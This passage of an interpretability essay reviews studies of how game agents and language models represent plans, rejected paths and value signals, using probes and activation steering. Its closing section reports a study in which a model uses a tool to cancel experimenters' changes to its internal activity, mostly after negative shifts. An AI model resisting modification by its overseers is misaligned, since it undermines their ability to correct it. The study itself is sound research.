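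The result is weak evidence that the agent weighs the two routes, because the intervention deletes the short route instead of making it look worse. Deleting a move from a chess program's list would also stop the program from playing it, whatever the move's score.

### How a blocked route disappears

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how another network of this design builds its plans. They found that many of its *channels*, each of which holds one number for every square, stand for directions. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there, so the researchers could read the plan without a probe. When they cleared what the 59 channels involved in planning had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels lowered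 it by 10.5%, while clearing 37 randomly chosen planning channels lowered it by 41.3%.

The network extends its routes using *kernels*, small grids of weights that compute a square's new number from the numbers around it. For example, one kernel copies "right" from a square to its right-hand neighbour, which extends the route by a square. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. They can turn, but the weights for turning are smaller, so a route tends to go straight for as long as possible. Walls produce negative numbers, which the kernels also spread back along the route.

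In one large level, a route growing backwards from the target goes straight through a junction, turns at a wall, and runs into a second wall. Negative numbers then spread back from the dead end and weaken the route until the junction's other branch, which connects to the box, replaces it. When the researchers made the negative numbers at the second wall positive, the network kept the bad route and tried to connect it through the wall.

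They repeated this change in other levels, at moments when part of a route was about to fade next to a negative number. The change prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in channels for distant moves and 48.9% of the time in channels for moves coming up soon, where negative numbers also have other functions.

The network can also represent two good routes at once. In a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down, both routes were active at first and about equally strong. Channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, so the slightly stronger route soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed these inhibitory connections, both routes stayed active.

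This network therefore has a separate state for each route, including the one it rejects, and both states are present before it settles on a route. The evidence is more direct than it was for Leela, because the researchers could watch the state for one route suppress the state for the other in the network's activations.

### Is pruning evaluation?

The strength of a route seems to be a score. Walls lower it, and the network favours the stronger route. The score can also be wrong, since the researchers made the network favour an impossible route without moving a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these scores to action values but note important differences.

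The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, so longer routes should have lower values, but the strengths don't follow this pattern. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects first and then suppresses the longer one.

The researchers gave the network a head start on two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When both needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. This suggests that the network follows whichever route reaches the target first, which is usually the shorter one, without comparing their lengths.

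I think pruning is evaluation in the weak sense used here, because it changes numbers that the choice then depends on. It resembles alpha-beta pruning in that respect. But the strengths are closer to action preferences than action values, because they don't estimate the reward from each route.

This account does not explain why moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network chooses. The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more networks of the same design, but a network with a different design might learn another method.

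### The path that a language model does not choose

Researchers can also look for plans in the activity of a language model, which has no grid of squares in which to store a route. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a maze in text form and asked it to reach a goal one step at a time. Like the Sokoban probes, theirs looked for what the model was going to do. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probes could recover a rough map and several of its upcoming moves. Afterwards, its activity carried less information about the map and more about the next move.

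In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for evidence that a model represents the path it rejects. Each puzzle described, in text, two paths through a set of states with arbitrary names. For example, action A might lead through K, M and P to a reward of 7, and action B through R, S and T to a reward of 3. The model had to answer "A" or "B". If it chose A, Sion tested whether a probe could tell from the model's activity just before the answer that S was the second state on the other path.

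Sion used Gemma-4-31B-it, a Google language model. In a preliminary test, it solved all 60 of the easier puzzles and 48 of 60 puzzles with paths as long as these. Three other models did little better than chance even on easy puzzles.

Sion first planned to decode the last state on the unchosen path. But in all 300 trial puzzles, this state had the lowest reward in the text, so a probe could have identified it without any information about the path. Sion switched to the second state and chose the analysis before running it once on held-out puzzles.

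These puzzles came in pairs that differed in the unchosen path but had the same best action, and the probe had to be right about both. Guessing among six states would succeed on about 2.8% of pairs. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but none of the model's internal activity, succeeded on 19.5%.

Most of the failure seems to be due to the probe. It identified each state by a set of numbers for its name that was the same in every puzzle. With these numbers, it couldn't reliably find even the first state on the chosen path, which the text gives directly. Sion then tried identifying each state by the model's activity when it read that state's name in the puzzle. In exploratory tests on other puzzles, the new probe found the second state on the unchosen path in both members of 68.8% of the pairs.

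But there are only two second states, M and S in our example, so a decoder can identify M, which is on the chosen path, and then pick the other one. This method scored 0.818, better than the probe that decoded S directly. The probe's apparent success could therefore have come entirely from information about the path the model took.

### Two worlds that differ only where it matters

Sion redesigned the puzzles to prevent this. The unchosen path now forked, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. In a matched puzzle, the two branches swapped roles, while the chosen path and the state names stayed the same. The probe had to identify the branch that led to the reward.

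The rules that differed between the two puzzles came after the names the probe used, so the model's activity at those names was identical in both. A decoder given only that activity and the model's choice would have to give the same answer for both puzzles, and would be right exactly half the time. To do better, the probe had to use information about the unchosen path from the model's activity just before the model answered.

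Sion originally planned to count the pairs of puzzles for which the probe got both answers right, expecting 25% by chance. But a probe that always gives opposite answers to the two puzzles gets both right half the time, even if it assigns those answers at random. Sion noticed this in simulations and scored each puzzle separately instead, for which chance accuracy is 50%.

The probe's accuracy was 0.521. If the activity contained no relevant information, a result at least this good would occur about 18% of the time (p = 0.18). The probe had passed two positive controls, which check that it can find information that should be there. It identified the first state on the chosen path from 12 candidates with an accuracy of 0.886, and the correct continuation of that path with an accuracy of 0.756. An earlier version had scored only 0.399 on the first control, so Sion collected more data before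 trying again.

An accuracy of 0.521 is too close to chance to show that the model represented the path it rejected. In another version, the rules that differed came before the names, and accuracy rose to 0.703. The model's activity therefore contained some information about the unchosen path, but this may only have reflected the rules the model had just read, so it doesn't show that the model followed the path.

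The result also doesn't show that the model had no such representation. The 95% interval for the accuracy runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so a small effect is still possible. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 groups of puzzles would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed, and decided not to run it. The probe examined only one layer at one point in the text. The positive controls show that it could detect information about the chosen path, but the model may store the other path differently. The second control was also easier than the main test, because it included puzzles in which the activity at the names was free to change.

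The model might also have evaluated the path and then discarded it. A chess program that keeps only the best move so far scores every move, but has no record of the others when its search ends. Or the model might never have needed the path, because it could find the highest reward in the text and trace the rules back to A or B.

### Unused paths that were also correct

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) got a more positive result in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They trained a network to compress a model's activity into a small set of codes, rather than training a probe to predict an answer. They then measured the mutual information between the code for the model's activity before it produced any output and the codes for different continuations.

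One task was to find a path, and some problems had more than one correct answer. The models' activity contained information about correct answers that the models didn't give. The amount of information depended on the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model.

The two studies are compatible. Sion looked for a path that was worse than the one the model chose, whereas the unused paths here were also correct. A model trained to predict text has to give some probability to every likely continuation, so representing several good ones is more useful for prediction than keeping track of a bad one.

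Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. It is an average over many problems, so it can't show what the model considered on any one of them. The problem in the model's input also allows both paths, and the model's activity may carry information about the unused path for that reason alone. Only an intervention could show whether the model uses that information.

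### A signal for how well things are going

Leela's value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. This estimate is a kind of value signal, but it doesn't compare one move with another, just as a driver's confidence of reaching the airport on time doesn't compare one route with another.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such a signal in language models that were solving problems. They trained a small network to predict from a model's activity whether the model's final answer would be right. They then removed the network's least important inputs, and its predictions hardly got worse even with less than 1% left. They called the remaining inputs *value neurons*.

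Before the model starts its answer, the value neurons predict only moderately well whether it will solve the problem. Given one problem that the model will solve and one that it won't, they score the first higher about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of problems. Question length alone gives 62%, and in one of the models it predicts better than the neurons on both sets. This comparison favors the neurons, because the researchers reported their results at whatever level of pruning worked best.

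Interventions had a much larger effect. Setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero lowered a model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Zeroing randomly chosen neurons instead left accuracy at 74.6%, and zeroing neurons that help to predict the next word left it at 76.4%. When the value neurons in one of the four layers were zeroed, accuracy fell by 3.0 percentage points on one set of factual questions and rose by 3.6 on another, so the damage was mostly to reasoning.

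The effect may be too large for the proposed explanation. A student who lost track of how well a calculation was going would make more mistakes but could still add, whereas removing the value neurons in one layer cut the model's accuracy to 1.2%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activity, and removing neurons of that kind could harm the model for other reasons. The Donkey Kong transistors posed the same problem. Raising or lowering the value estimate would be a better test than deleting it, because we could check whether the model gave up on an approach when the estimate was lowered.

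Xu and colleagues also found a small set of neurons whose activity predicted changes in the model's chance of success. They named these neurons after the brain's dopamine neurons, which signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. To measure the changes, the researchers had the model finish the problem several times from the end of each paragraph of its answer. If it succeeded 30% of the time before a paragraph and 80% after it, that paragraph had raised its chances by 50 points. They tested the neurons only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 points.

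A signal like this can be used to score options. The researchers generated four possible next paragraphs, used the neurons to score each one, and kept the one with the highest score. Averaged over three models, this method solved 72.3% of the problems, compared with 66.1% when they picked a paragraph at random. But outside code, not the model itself, listed and compared the options, as it did for the stronger of the two chess players built from Leela's network.

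### A score for each option

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for scores for individual options. They repeatedly had the model Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction. From these choices they fitted a utility for each task, a number representing how strongly the model preferred it. They then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activity after it had read that task alone. For new tasks, the correlation between the predicted and fitted utilities was about 0.87.

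The probe might have been detecting only the type of task. To check this, the researchers trained a second probe on a separate network that encodes the content of a text, and this second probe predicted the utilities less well. They also told Gemma to play an evil character. The first probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points higher than harmful ones by default, but it scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher under this instruction. The second probe still scored harmless tasks higher.

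Next, the researchers put two tasks in the same prompt. They shifted Gemma's activity on the words of one task in the direction that the probe associates with higher utility, and on the words of the other in the opposite direction. The chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the size and sign of the shift. Random shifts of the same size had no effect.

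This experiment comes close to meeting the requirement that changing an option's score should change the choice, because it changed only the activity associated with the tasks and not the tasks themselves. But Hayden and Niv's problem applies here too, because the utilities came from Gemma's choices. The probe may therefore have found a tendency to choose a task rather than an estimate of how good the task would be.

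If the activity carries scores, changing it should reverse the choice only when the change is larger than the gap between the two tasks' scores. Changing one task at a time gives weak evidence for this. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one made Gemma reject it, but raising one had little effect, perhaps because most harmless tasks already scored near the top.

### When a good state becomes a good place

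Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, connected the two kinds of signal. To find a direction in a model's activity for *valence*, which is how good or bad a state is, they compared passages about states such as contentment with passages about states such as dread. The model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names six times each, wrote about every visit, and finally chose which zone to continue in.

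A language model stores some of its activity for each word it reads and uses it later. Berg and Kaiser had the model write its descriptions normally, then had it reread the same words while they shifted its activity towards good or bad valence during the visits to one zone. They stopped shifting the activity before asking the model to choose, so the text was the same in every condition and only the stored activity differed.

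In five of the seven models tested, positive shifts made the model more likely to choose that zone and negative shifts made it less likely. In the main model, OLMo-2-32B, larger shifts had larger effects, while the effects of 24 random directions centred near zero. Directions for unrelated contrasts, such as indoors versus outdoors, had smaller effects than the valence direction in those five models.

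When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather *avoid*, the effect of the stored activity reversed in all five models. A score for that zone would produce this reversal, but a simple command to name it would not.

The score also seems to be tied to the zone and not to the visitor. In some conversations, the visitor was someone called Maya instead of the model. Shifting the model's activity during Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as shifting it during its own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. The shift also changed which zone the model expected a third person, Sam, to choose, although Sam had visited neither.

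This is good evidence that these models can attach a value to an option and use that value later. But the experimenters supplied the value, so the result doesn't show how often models do this on their own. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models without a clear effect, even though Gilg and colleagues could control nearly all its choices between tasks. In that model, the direction for pleasant states may differ from the one for preferred tasks.

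In a final experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that cancelled any change to its activity. It used the tool on about 35% of turns when the change was strongly negative, compared with about 7% for changes in random directions and 4–5% for positive changes. A second tool let it bring the change back, and it used this at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations after a strongly positive change and in 10% after no change, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

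The model therefore seems to act on how things are going, at least when they are going badly. But it may not have compared cancelling the change with leaving it alone. A bad state could trigger the tool directly, as a cold room makes a thermostat's metal strip switch on the heating.
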